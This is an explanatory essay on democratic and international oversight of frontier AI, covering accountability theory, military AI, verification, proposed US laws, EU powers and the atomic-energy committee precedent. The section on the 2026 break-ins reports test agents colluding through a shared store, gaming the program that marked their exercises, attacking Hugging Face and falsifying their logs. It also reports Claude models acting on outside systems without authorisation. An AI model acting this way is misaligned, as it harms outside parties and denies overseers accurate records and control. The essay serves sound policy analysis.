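# Democratic oversight of advanced AI and international monitoring of its military use

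## What democratic oversight of advanced AI has to do

Democratic oversight of advanced AI means the arrangements that let a country's legislature, courts, auditors and public find out how companies and government agencies build and use the most capable AI systems, question the people responsible, and change what they do. "Frontier AI" usually refers to the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and to the work of building them. A single general-purpose system can write text, analyse images, produce software and operate a computer. A frontier developer is a company or state body that builds frontier systems. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

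Armed forces also use these systems, so oversight has an international layer as well as a national one. A national overseer is a body outside the chain of command, such as a committee, regulator or inspector general, that checks how AI is built or used in its own country. An international monitor is a body that several states set up to check whether each of them keeps an agreed rule, and none yet exists for military AI.

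### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose writing team included more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean very large amounts of text, images and other material. In pre-training, they run it through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of adjustable connection strengths called weights, and a learning procedure corrects the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Outsiders could monitor even this stage by measuring compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, in chips or arithmetic operations.

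Post-training refines the model with further examples and rewards for good outputs. Developers alternate post-training with tests until the model meets their specifications. At this stage, an outside evaluator could run its own tests or review the developer's. Next, engineers combine the model with filters, search tools, or software that turns it into an agent, a system that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human supervision. The developer then deploys the system externally, to customers or the public, or internally, to its own staff. After an external release, users, journalists and academic researchers see what the system does.

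Outsiders know least about how AI companies use their own models internally. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often run internal versions that comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. Staff may let a system read private code, alter it, or start training another model. Internal use doesn't produce the complaints and press reports that follow a public product, so a regulator learns of it only if the company discloses it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols before and during testing. As of January 2026, laws in California and New York covered internal use, but they required confidential summaries of risk, without the underlying test data or any independent check. According to Charnock, Mehta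 Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a fuller account would include the capabilities of the models in internal use, what staff use them for, the safety measures around them, and who governs them.

The gap has grown more important over the past year. Sources told Mills (2026), for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People inside the companies have debated keeping future models for internal use only, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It was also delaying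 the training of its latest model, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). A public body whose powers began at release would have had no say in the decision about training.

### Accountability and its four questions

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a parliament, a court or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This meaning is narrower than the usual one. Bovens compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and politicians use it for almost anything they approve of.

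This definition excludes a company that publishes safety reports only when it chooses to, because it is under no obligation. It also excludes a government that posts documents online without addressing a specific forum, which is why Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability. The requirement of consequences is the most disputed part, since some scholars think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and counts informal ones, such as a ruined reputation or pressure on a minister to resign. The forum does not have to impose them itself. Many audit offices, for example, can expose waste but cannot order a remedy, so they rely on parliament to press the minister.

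This section concerns domestic accountability, which is the accountability of a government and its armed forces to their own legislature, courts, auditors and public. Applying the definition to any institution means asking four questions: who gets the information, who can ask questions, who decides, and what happens after a breach.

The question of who decides goes slightly beyond Bovens's idea of accountability, which looks backwards, although he notes that officials who expect a bad verdict often change course beforehand. He classes an order issued in advance as control, a wider category. A verdict may be worth very little after a missile launch, or once anyone can download a model's weights. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a decision cannot be reversed, control is meaningful only if somebody can prevent or constrain it in time. So it matters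 both who judges past conduct and who can stop an action beforehand. The paper also warns that a written record with a name on it makes someone answerable, but that the name is "decoration" if the record can change nothing.

An institution can do well on one question and badly on another. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that democratic governments must set the rules, rather than companies acting alone. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, test the most capable ones before public release. CAISI would get the information and could recommend changes, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. Bills in Congress treat this division of powers differently.

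Democracies already have several kinds of forum, with different powers:

- Legislatures write the law, vote the money, and can summon ministers, officials and company executives to testify.
- Regulators apply the law to particular firms, and where statute allows they can demand documents, run tests, refuse permission or impose fines.
- Courts rule on whether conduct was lawful and can order a remedy, but they wait for somebody to bring a case.
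- Auditors trace public spending and, increasingly, ask whether it achieved anything.
- Inspectors general investigate waste and wrongdoing in a government department from a position of some independence, and usually recommend rather than command.
- The public votes, campaigns and reads what journalists uncover, though Bovens doubts that citizens' panels amount to full accountability where they lack the power to judge or sanction.

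These forums want different information and apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. He also describes the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to establish who inside a large organisation contributed what. Military AI makes this harder because one company trains the model, a contractor builds it into a product, a commander authorises its use and an operator acts on its output. If someone is wrongfully killed, each of them can blame another.

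### Military uses of AI

Some military uses of AI are mundane logistics tasks, such as predicting which engine parts will fail, planning supply routes and drafting paperwork. Mistakes in these tasks waste time and money, and an ordinary auditor can usually trace them.

Intelligence work is more sensitive. Analysts use AI to search satellite images, intercepted messages and hours of drone video. The US Defense Department began Project Maven in 2017 with the drone video task. If the analysis misidentifies something, other people may base decisions on the mistake. In targeting, software may propose or rank targets, match weapons to them and estimate the danger to civilians. A person normally approves the strike, but an officer with a long list and a few seconds for each entry may approve targets without really checking them. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets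 without further human action. AI can also find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's computers.

Nuclear command is the extreme case. AI could interpret early-warning data, advise leaders or manage communications, all roles that fall well short of launching weapons. Trusting a machine's warning was already dangerous before AI. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system gave a false warning of American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm.

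An army could use the same general-purpose model for tasks as different as summarising maintenance logs and summarising intercepted calls, so an overseer who examined only the model would learn little about what the army does with it. The overseer would also need records of use and access to staff who could explain them. Civilian AI rules often give no right to either, because they contain a defence exclusion, a clause that exempts military or national security activity from a law or treaty.

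### How an international monitor can find things out

The least expensive method is the declaration, in which a state reports what it holds or does on a form that all the parties have agreed. A declaration gives the monitor specific claims to check and makes it possible to catch the state in a lie, but by itself it is only as reliable as the state is honest. Verification covers the methods a monitor uses to test whether declarations are true and complete.

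Rival states have accepted on-site inspections before. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open their missile sites to each other's inspectors. Host states worry about what else inspectors will see. The usual answer is managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets, for instance by covering equipment or restricting the inspectors' route.

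Technical measurement uses instruments such as satellites, seismometers, cameras and tamper-evident seals. It can run continuously and does not depend on anyone's willingness to talk. For AI, the obvious things to measure are chips, buildings and electricity. Measuring them helps to check whether a state is obeying a limit on how much compute it may use. It helps much less with a rule about what the state may use AI for, because a data centre serving a hospital can look the same from outside as one serving a military targeting cell.

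In peer review, officials from other states read a government's report, question its representatives and publish recommendations. States accept it readily because it requires no access to secret sites and the consequences are light, mostly embarrassment. Of the four methods, it is the closest to the questioning Bovens describes, but the weakest at establishing facts that a government wants to hide.

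### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Many looked for ways to trick the program that marked the exercises. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the marking worked. The agents also worked on falsifying their own logs, which any overseer would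 depend on, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July, according to a brief by a UN-mandated scientific panel that Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance about more capable systems.

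After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and on 30 July reported three cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems. The prompts had stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which staff had found only in August while assembling files for METR. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests,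 according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

None of these tests was military, and both companies let outsiders in. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total, at the company's invitation. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information from their report, although METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators stand by their findings but write that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction. Anthropic's agreement with METR offers wider access, including to staff, for eight weeks, and can be extended by mutual consent. On the four questions, the outsiders in both arrangements got information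 and could ask for more, but they decided nothing about the models and could not impose penalties.

According to The Decoder, METR has since said that such an investigation needs, among other things, the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. A monitor of military AI would need much the same, plus records of how units had used the systems in operations. Governments classify that kind of material and often withhold it from their own legislatures. American law, for example, allows the president to limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight members of Congress.

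To test a state's declarations about military AI, an international monitor needs access to secrets that the state may not share with its own elected representatives. A government that grants this access may end up explaining itself to foreign inspectors in confidence, then citing that confidentiality as a reason not to answer its own parliament.

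## A federal regulator for frontier developers

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier AI, so in 2026 the federal government has influenced developers mainly through presidential policy and with the companies' consent. In early June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up voluntary national security assessments of new models. Jordan Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the order ruled out compulsory licensing before release. Mills also reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain export licences for its Mythos and Fable models because researchers had found ways around the safeguards. The United States had never applied export controls directly to model weights. But export controls govern transfers to foreigners, and give no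 one authority over whether a company trains a model or uses it internally.

By mid-September the leading companies had also agreed voluntarily to show outsiders more of their work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed this in a coalition letter to Senate leaders but pointed out that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The White House has since become more demanding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says a licensing bill now before the Senate would in effect formalise what the administration already does. It also reports that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

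A president can drop a practice like this as easily as adopt it, and a court would have little statutory text to judge it by. The plans before Congress would put federal powers over frontier AI into law. They differ most on who, if anyone, could stop a model.

### OpenAI's blueprint

In its plan, published on 2 June, OpenAI proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent, place its director directly under a cabinet-level official, and give it classified computing facilities and freedom to hire quickly. Once CAISI had enough staff, its pre-release evaluation of the most capable models would become compulsory. The evaluation would cover abilities and safeguards, but CAISI could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings along with its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without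 penalty.

Besides this evaluation, OpenAI proposes duties that several states already impose, such as publishing safety frameworks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Large developers would hire an outside firm every year to audit their compliance. Organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess internal deployments and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Congress would then preempt, or override, state laws on the same risks. The government could refuse a model outright only as a customer. OpenAI suggests that federal agencies should not use frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation.

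Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined what each provision of the blueprint would need in order to work. Khan's main objection is that a developer must undergo the evaluation but may ignore the result. The only remaining pressure on the developer would be bad publicity before release and legal liability afterwards. Khan considers that workable for most risks but weak for catastrophes, because a damages award cannot undo one. The deadline weakens the rule further, because developers would receive automatic permission if CAISI missed it, which is most likely when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should trigger a time-limited extension instead. A House draft of the time implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects scarce specialists and classified facilities to strain that budget more than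 computing time would.

Khan credits the design with one virtue, which is that no single official could censor what a company releases. Censorship is a serious concern for general-purpose systems that people use to write and to find information. But the blueprint achieves this by giving up the only means of blocking a release outright.

Another difficulty is that Congress could preempt state law before a federal system is ready to replace it, leaving developers under neither, possibly for years. Preemption takes a single vote, but methods for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control do not exist yet, and neither does a supply of qualified auditors. Unsettled definitions could cause further delay. OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although several duties depend on the phrase, and Khan points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which after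 four years still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident.

The developer would also control the information disclosed, since it would write its own safety framework, report on its own compliance and choose what to redact. The yearly audit would check whether the company had followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete or the redactions fair. Khan proposes that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator in confidence and that an independent party rule on disputed redactions. OpenAI's incident reports would cover only deployed models, so an unreleased model that broke out of a test could fall outside the reporting duty. The summer's attacks exposed roughly this danger.

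### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. They had cut it down from a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The July version gave the Commerce Secretary the power to halt a model's development, release, or internal use, which OpenAI had not proposed.

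Larger developers have more ordinary duties. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations must publish a report on it and notify the Commerce Department of critical incidents. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and report catastrophic risks from internal use. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion must retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor that the department licenses.

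An auditor checks whether the company has kept to its own framework, while a verifier has access to unredacted records at any time and judges whether the company's precautions are good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines good enough as precautions that leave a model's anticipated benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. The July text let a licensed contractor make this judgement first. That is a strange task to give a private firm, because although an engineer can estimate how often a safeguard fails, deciding how much economic benefit justifies a small chance of mass death is a political judgement.

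A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of event, such as help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order based on a preliminary determination. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

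The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal district court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, notes that a wilful breach could also bring up to ten years in prison.

On paper, this answers all four questions about accountability, but the emergency power would be hard to trigger. OpenAI's engineers did not understand what was happening until July, so nobody could have told the Secretary before then that there was anything to stop. Even in July, it is doubtful that an official could have found that more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage was impending. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests, as Kelley (2026) reported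 in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Such rules would apply earlier than an emergency power.

The text has other gaps. Officials could raise the 10²⁶ threshold by regulation but not lower it, so a model built with less compute would not be covered, however capable it was. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", and therefore lawful military use. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, also objected that an employee who saw a violation would have no way to report it.

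Trahan released a revised version on 19 November. It would create an Office of AI Security led by an official whom the Senate must confirm, whereas the July version would have let the Commerce Secretary alone appoint the equivalent officer. Confirmation lets senators question the regulator in public before the job begins. Developers would be assigned evaluators instead of picking their own, which removes the worst feature of the earlier audits. The office could issue correction orders, giving it an option between publishing criticism and declaring an emergency. States could keep stronger laws. Even so, Hashim and colleagues rate it the least prescriptive of the three main current bills.

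None of this is close to being law. LegiScan's record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the July bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

### Rival plans for stopping a model

On the same day as Trahan's revision, three House members from both parties published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include compulsory safety frameworks, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A discussion draft followed within two weeks. In the Senate, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a company could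 release an advanced model.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would make developers join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code and weights on request. Nobody could deploy an advanced model without taking part, but the bill would not require the model to pass the tests. The department would only later recommend a permanent system to Congress.

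Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Lieu's office in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that companies would also have to build the technical means to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Without them, an order to stop is of little use if copies of a model are running in many data centres.

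Anthropic's position has changed since June, when it proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation safety. Under that regime, as Khan notes, the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. A much narrower draft bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, leaked in October. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the government could act only against imminent, catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, from Tom's Hardware, puts the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and says only the Commerce Department could in effect stop a model. The department would first have to show a court that the risk was real, according to The Next Web, and evaluators would need no licence.

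Critics accused Anthropic of letting technology firms set an acceptable body count. Anthropic did not invent the numbers, which are nearly the same in the FRONTIER Act and California's law. The more important difference is when a court gets involved. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an order would take effect and the company could challenge it afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft would leave the model running while the government argued its case.

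| Plan | Trigger | Who decides | Courts and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint | Planned public release | The developer, after CAISI's evaluation | Liability for severe harm; unspecified penalties for breaking the duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Court review after the order; up to $10 million a day, and prison for wilful breach |
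| SAFE AI Act outline | Serious and immediate danger | Federal government | "Due process", with no court named in the sponsors' release; civil penalties |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | New Commerce Department regulator | No release without approval |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Deployment outside the testing programme | Energy Department runs the programme | Ordinary court review; at least $1 million a day |
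| AI Kill Switch Act | Possible catastrophic harm | Homeland Security Department | Orders to shut down or slow a model |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department, if a court agrees | Government must prove the risk in court before blocking a model |

### One national rule or several

The White House has long argued for a single, light national standard. Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, said that fifty sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states were in effect regulating companies beyond their borders. It told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters in Congress also make an international argument. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary in Bloomberg Government,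 warns that other nations are shaping technical standards around their own interests and argues that the United States should not give up its influence over those standards.

The three main state laws on frontier safety so far are those of California, New York and Illinois. All three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law requires a developer to publish a safety framework and review it every year. The developer must also report a critical incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law*. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations.

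OpenAI describes the three state laws as sharing common requirements and wants Congress to build on them. Khan replies that they do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. They can both be right, because a company that satisfies one law will have done most of the work for the others but will still have to fill in three sets of forms. For a developer that spends billions on training, that is more a nuisance than an obstacle, and the start-ups in the White House's argument mostly fall below the thresholds. A stronger reason for a national rule than the compliance burden is that these state laws mainly oblige companies to disclose and report, while a federal regulator could hold evidence and powers that no state has.

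That argument supports a federal floor better than it supports preemption. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have preempted state law for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Opponents quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it "a giveaway to the AI industry". In July the sponsors narrowed the clause to transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, leaving in place general laws, rules for people who use AI, and laws protecting children. By December, none of the three leading bills would preempt stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues, who called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

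### Powers already in force in Europe

The European Union has the kind of regulator that Congress is still debating. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts the European Commission in charge of supervising general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from developers, and if those are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

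A developer that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, and can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. The strictest duties apply to models that pose what the EU AI Act calls systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The Commission can act without showing that a catastrophe is imminent.

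The Act covers models that companies place on the European market. The Commission could take an American model off that market, but it has no comparable power over what the developer trains or runs privately in San Francisco. The Act excludes military uses entirely.

Britain instead relies on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 and which is part of the science and technology department. Parliament has never given the institute statutory powers, so developers let it test their models by agreement, often before release. It has strong technical staff and publishes findings that companies would rather not see, such as its August report on a Claude model. But it cannot require a developer to provide a model, and if its testers found something alarming, they could only tell the company, ministers and the public. OpenAI proposes a similar role for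 CAISI, except that the American evaluation would be compulsory.

### What an outside assessor can establish

Nearly all of these plans rely on outsiders being able to tell whether a model is dangerous. METR tested that assumption in October 2026, when it published a review of Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. METR saw material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report.

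METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it relied mainly on the limits of what the models could do and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. The confidential examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

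Access let METR correct a flattering public picture, which a reader of redacted reports cannot do. But it did not let METR establish that the models were safe, and a judgement that rests on models' limited abilities stops being valid as models improve. A verifier under the July FRONTIER Act would have had to say whether a company's precautions were sufficient on evidence of about this quality. An honest verifier might often answer that nobody knows, but the bill gave the Commerce Secretary emergency power only on a finding that catastrophe was imminent. Under licensing, as in the MONITOR Act, the developer would instead have to wait until the regulator was satisfied.

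### Capture and delay

Critics of a strong regulator fear that the companies will come to control it. A handful of firms employ most of the people with relevant expertise and pay far more than the government does. Khan thinks a revolving door between them and CAISI is close to unavoidable. A subtler danger is that if developers help write the tests that define a dangerous model, and also supply the data, their preferences will enter the law without a vote in Congress. Khan argues that even a neutral statute would in effect be an industry regime if it relied on benchmarks written by the industry.

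Private assessors do not solve this by themselves. Safety claims still rest on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which proposes a separate body to accredit and fund assessors. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to prove its independence from the industry to get a licence. It would lose the licence if models it had passed proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give a verifier a reason to be strict, but the company would still have hired it, and there might be only a few customers in the market.

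Khan favours looking seriously at government assessors. Private assessors make sense when there is too much work for officials to do themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, similarly argues that the government should do the assessing at first and hand over gradually if a healthy private market develops, always keeping its own authority to act. Whether the assessors are public or private, published methods, cooling-off periods for staff and final authorship by the public body would limit the industry's influence. Trahan's assigned evaluators are a modest version of the same idea, and probably the most cost-effective reform.

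The other complaint is delay. Developers release new models every few months, and a slow evaluation could keep a useful one from hospitals or from people defending computer networks. This is a fair reason for the deadline OpenAI wants, but it does not justify treating a missed deadline as approval. An extension with a fixed limit would keep officials under pressure and give them time to finish. A regulator could also assess a company's practices continuously, so that little remained to do at release.

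A president could also use the power to stop models to punish a company. The July FRONTIER Act has the better safeguards against that. It requires written reasons and a judge's involvement, makes orders expire, and puts the burden of proof on the Secretary. Americans for Responsible Innovation would also have the whole system lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### The courts

Whatever Congress does, some cases will reach judges. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, which the state alleges was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court must now consider what precautions a developer owes to outsiders while it tests a dangerous system, a question that no regulator had the power to decide beforehand.

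Unlike the voluntary investigations, a lawsuit lets lawyers question OpenAI's staff under oath and compel the company to produce documents, and OpenAI does not choose the dates or edit the findings. But a case like this may take years, and OpenAI will have long since replaced the models in question by the time the judge rules. The standard of care is also unsettled. Khan faults OpenAI's blueprint for promising liability for "severe harms" without saying what conduct would make a developer liable, and the questions about foreseeability are still hard when a state is the plaintiff.

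California could bring its case because the federal government had not taken over the matter. The Washington Examiner reported that under the June draft of the federal bill, state attorneys general could have sued companies that broke the new rules, but the federal government could have immediately put any such suit on hold by filing its own.

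## A legislative committee for a secret technology

A court can examine a dangerous technology only after somebody has sued, and Congress wanted to know more about nuclear energy, and sooner. From 1946 to 1977, it had a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose 18 members had access to nuclear secrets and argued with officials about decisions that were still pending. In December 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed copying this committee for AI safety (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*).

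### Congress and the atomic secret

During the Second World War, hardly anyone in Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The executive branch spread its funding requests for the project across several agencies' budgets, and four committee chairmen got them approved. *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the Congressional Research Service's 2004 history of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, reports that Green and Rosenthal, who published a study of the committee in 1961, suspected that this informal group was the precedent for it.

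After Hiroshima, the War Department drafted a bill that would have kept the military closely involved in atomic energy. President Truman backed it, then privately withdrew his support because it limited his power to dismiss the people in charge. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, wrote the alternative that became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members in charge of the programme and created the Joint Committee to oversee it. Many members of Congress disliked giving five officials so much power. According to the Congressional Research Service, this unease may explain why they accepted such a strong overseer.

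Each chamber supplied nine members to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, at most five of them from one party. The 18 members decided by simple majority, so the House members and the senators did not need to agree separately. Senator Arthur Vandenberg had argued in 1945, about an earlier Senate panel, that the military would more readily trust a small group with secrets. Party leaders mostly chose senior members, many from the armed services and foreign relations committees. Members could keep their other assignments and had no term limit, so few left. By its own account, the committee became fully operational with the new Congress in 1947.

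### From information to influence

Section 15(b) of the 1946 Act required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. The word "currently" mattered because the committee insisted on hearing about decisions before officials made them. The committee averaged about 20 staff, when the law limited most standing committees to four professionals and six clerks. It could also borrow the commission's experts and facilities. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and told every other agency to supply whatever atomic information the committee requested.

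The rest of Congress saw much less. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. The 1954 Act also let the committee classify information it produced, which helped keep other committees out.

Every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy went to the Joint Committee. Normally, House and Senate committees write separate bills, and a temporary conference committee negotiates a common text. The Joint Committee sent the same report to both chambers, which rarely changed its recommendations. Only four of its annual authorisation bills, which permit an agency's programmes, needed a conference, and the Joint Committee's own members then negotiated for both chambers.

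The committee gained these powers gradually. The 1946 Act had authorised the commission's work permanently, so the committee at first had little control over spending, and Green and Rosenthal describe it as fairly passive until 1949. Congress began requiring yearly authorisation for new construction in 1954 and for all the commission's work in 1963. From 1951 the committee also had a form of legislative veto, which let Congress block an executive action without passing a law. For example, before the commission could exchange restricted atomic data with another country, the committee had to have the proposal for 30 days while Congress was in session. Officials usually compromised before it came to a veto.

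The committee and the commission fought hardest over information. Admiral Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953, also advised President Eisenhower, and he withheld some material, saying that his advice to the president was confidential. Senator Clinton Anderson led the attack on him. Richard Baker, a Senate historian, traces Anderson's hostility to his conviction that Congress must take part in the work of executive agencies. Strauss declined another term in 1958. The committee agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after McCone assured it that he shared its view of how to run the commission. McCone later sided with the committee even against the president's budget policy.

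The committee and the commission made decisions together, although formally the committee only received information and asked questions while the commission decided. The committee could not impose fines, but a commission chairman who didn't cooperate could lose programmes, money or reappointment. H. L. Nieburg, a political scientist writing in 1962, reported that the committee had received credit for the decision to build the hydrogen bomb and for saving the nuclear submarine *Nautilus* from a hostile navy leadership. He attributed the committee's success to an executive branch that could not or would not push back. The statute alone didn't guarantee that success. In 1973 the commission's new chairman, Dixie Lee Ray, reorganised its staff without the committee's approval, and the committee was too divided to stop her.

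### Why Congress abolished it

The committee's 18 legislators held the executive to account but were hardly accountable to anyone themselves. Green and Rosenthal, who admired much of the committee's work, concluded that it was largely exempt from control by Congress. It settled important questions in private negotiation with officials, then gave the two chambers one finished bill instead of several to choose from. It therefore ended up reviewing decisions it had helped make. Craig Hosmer, a Republican member, complained in 1960 that neither side clearly understood which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission.

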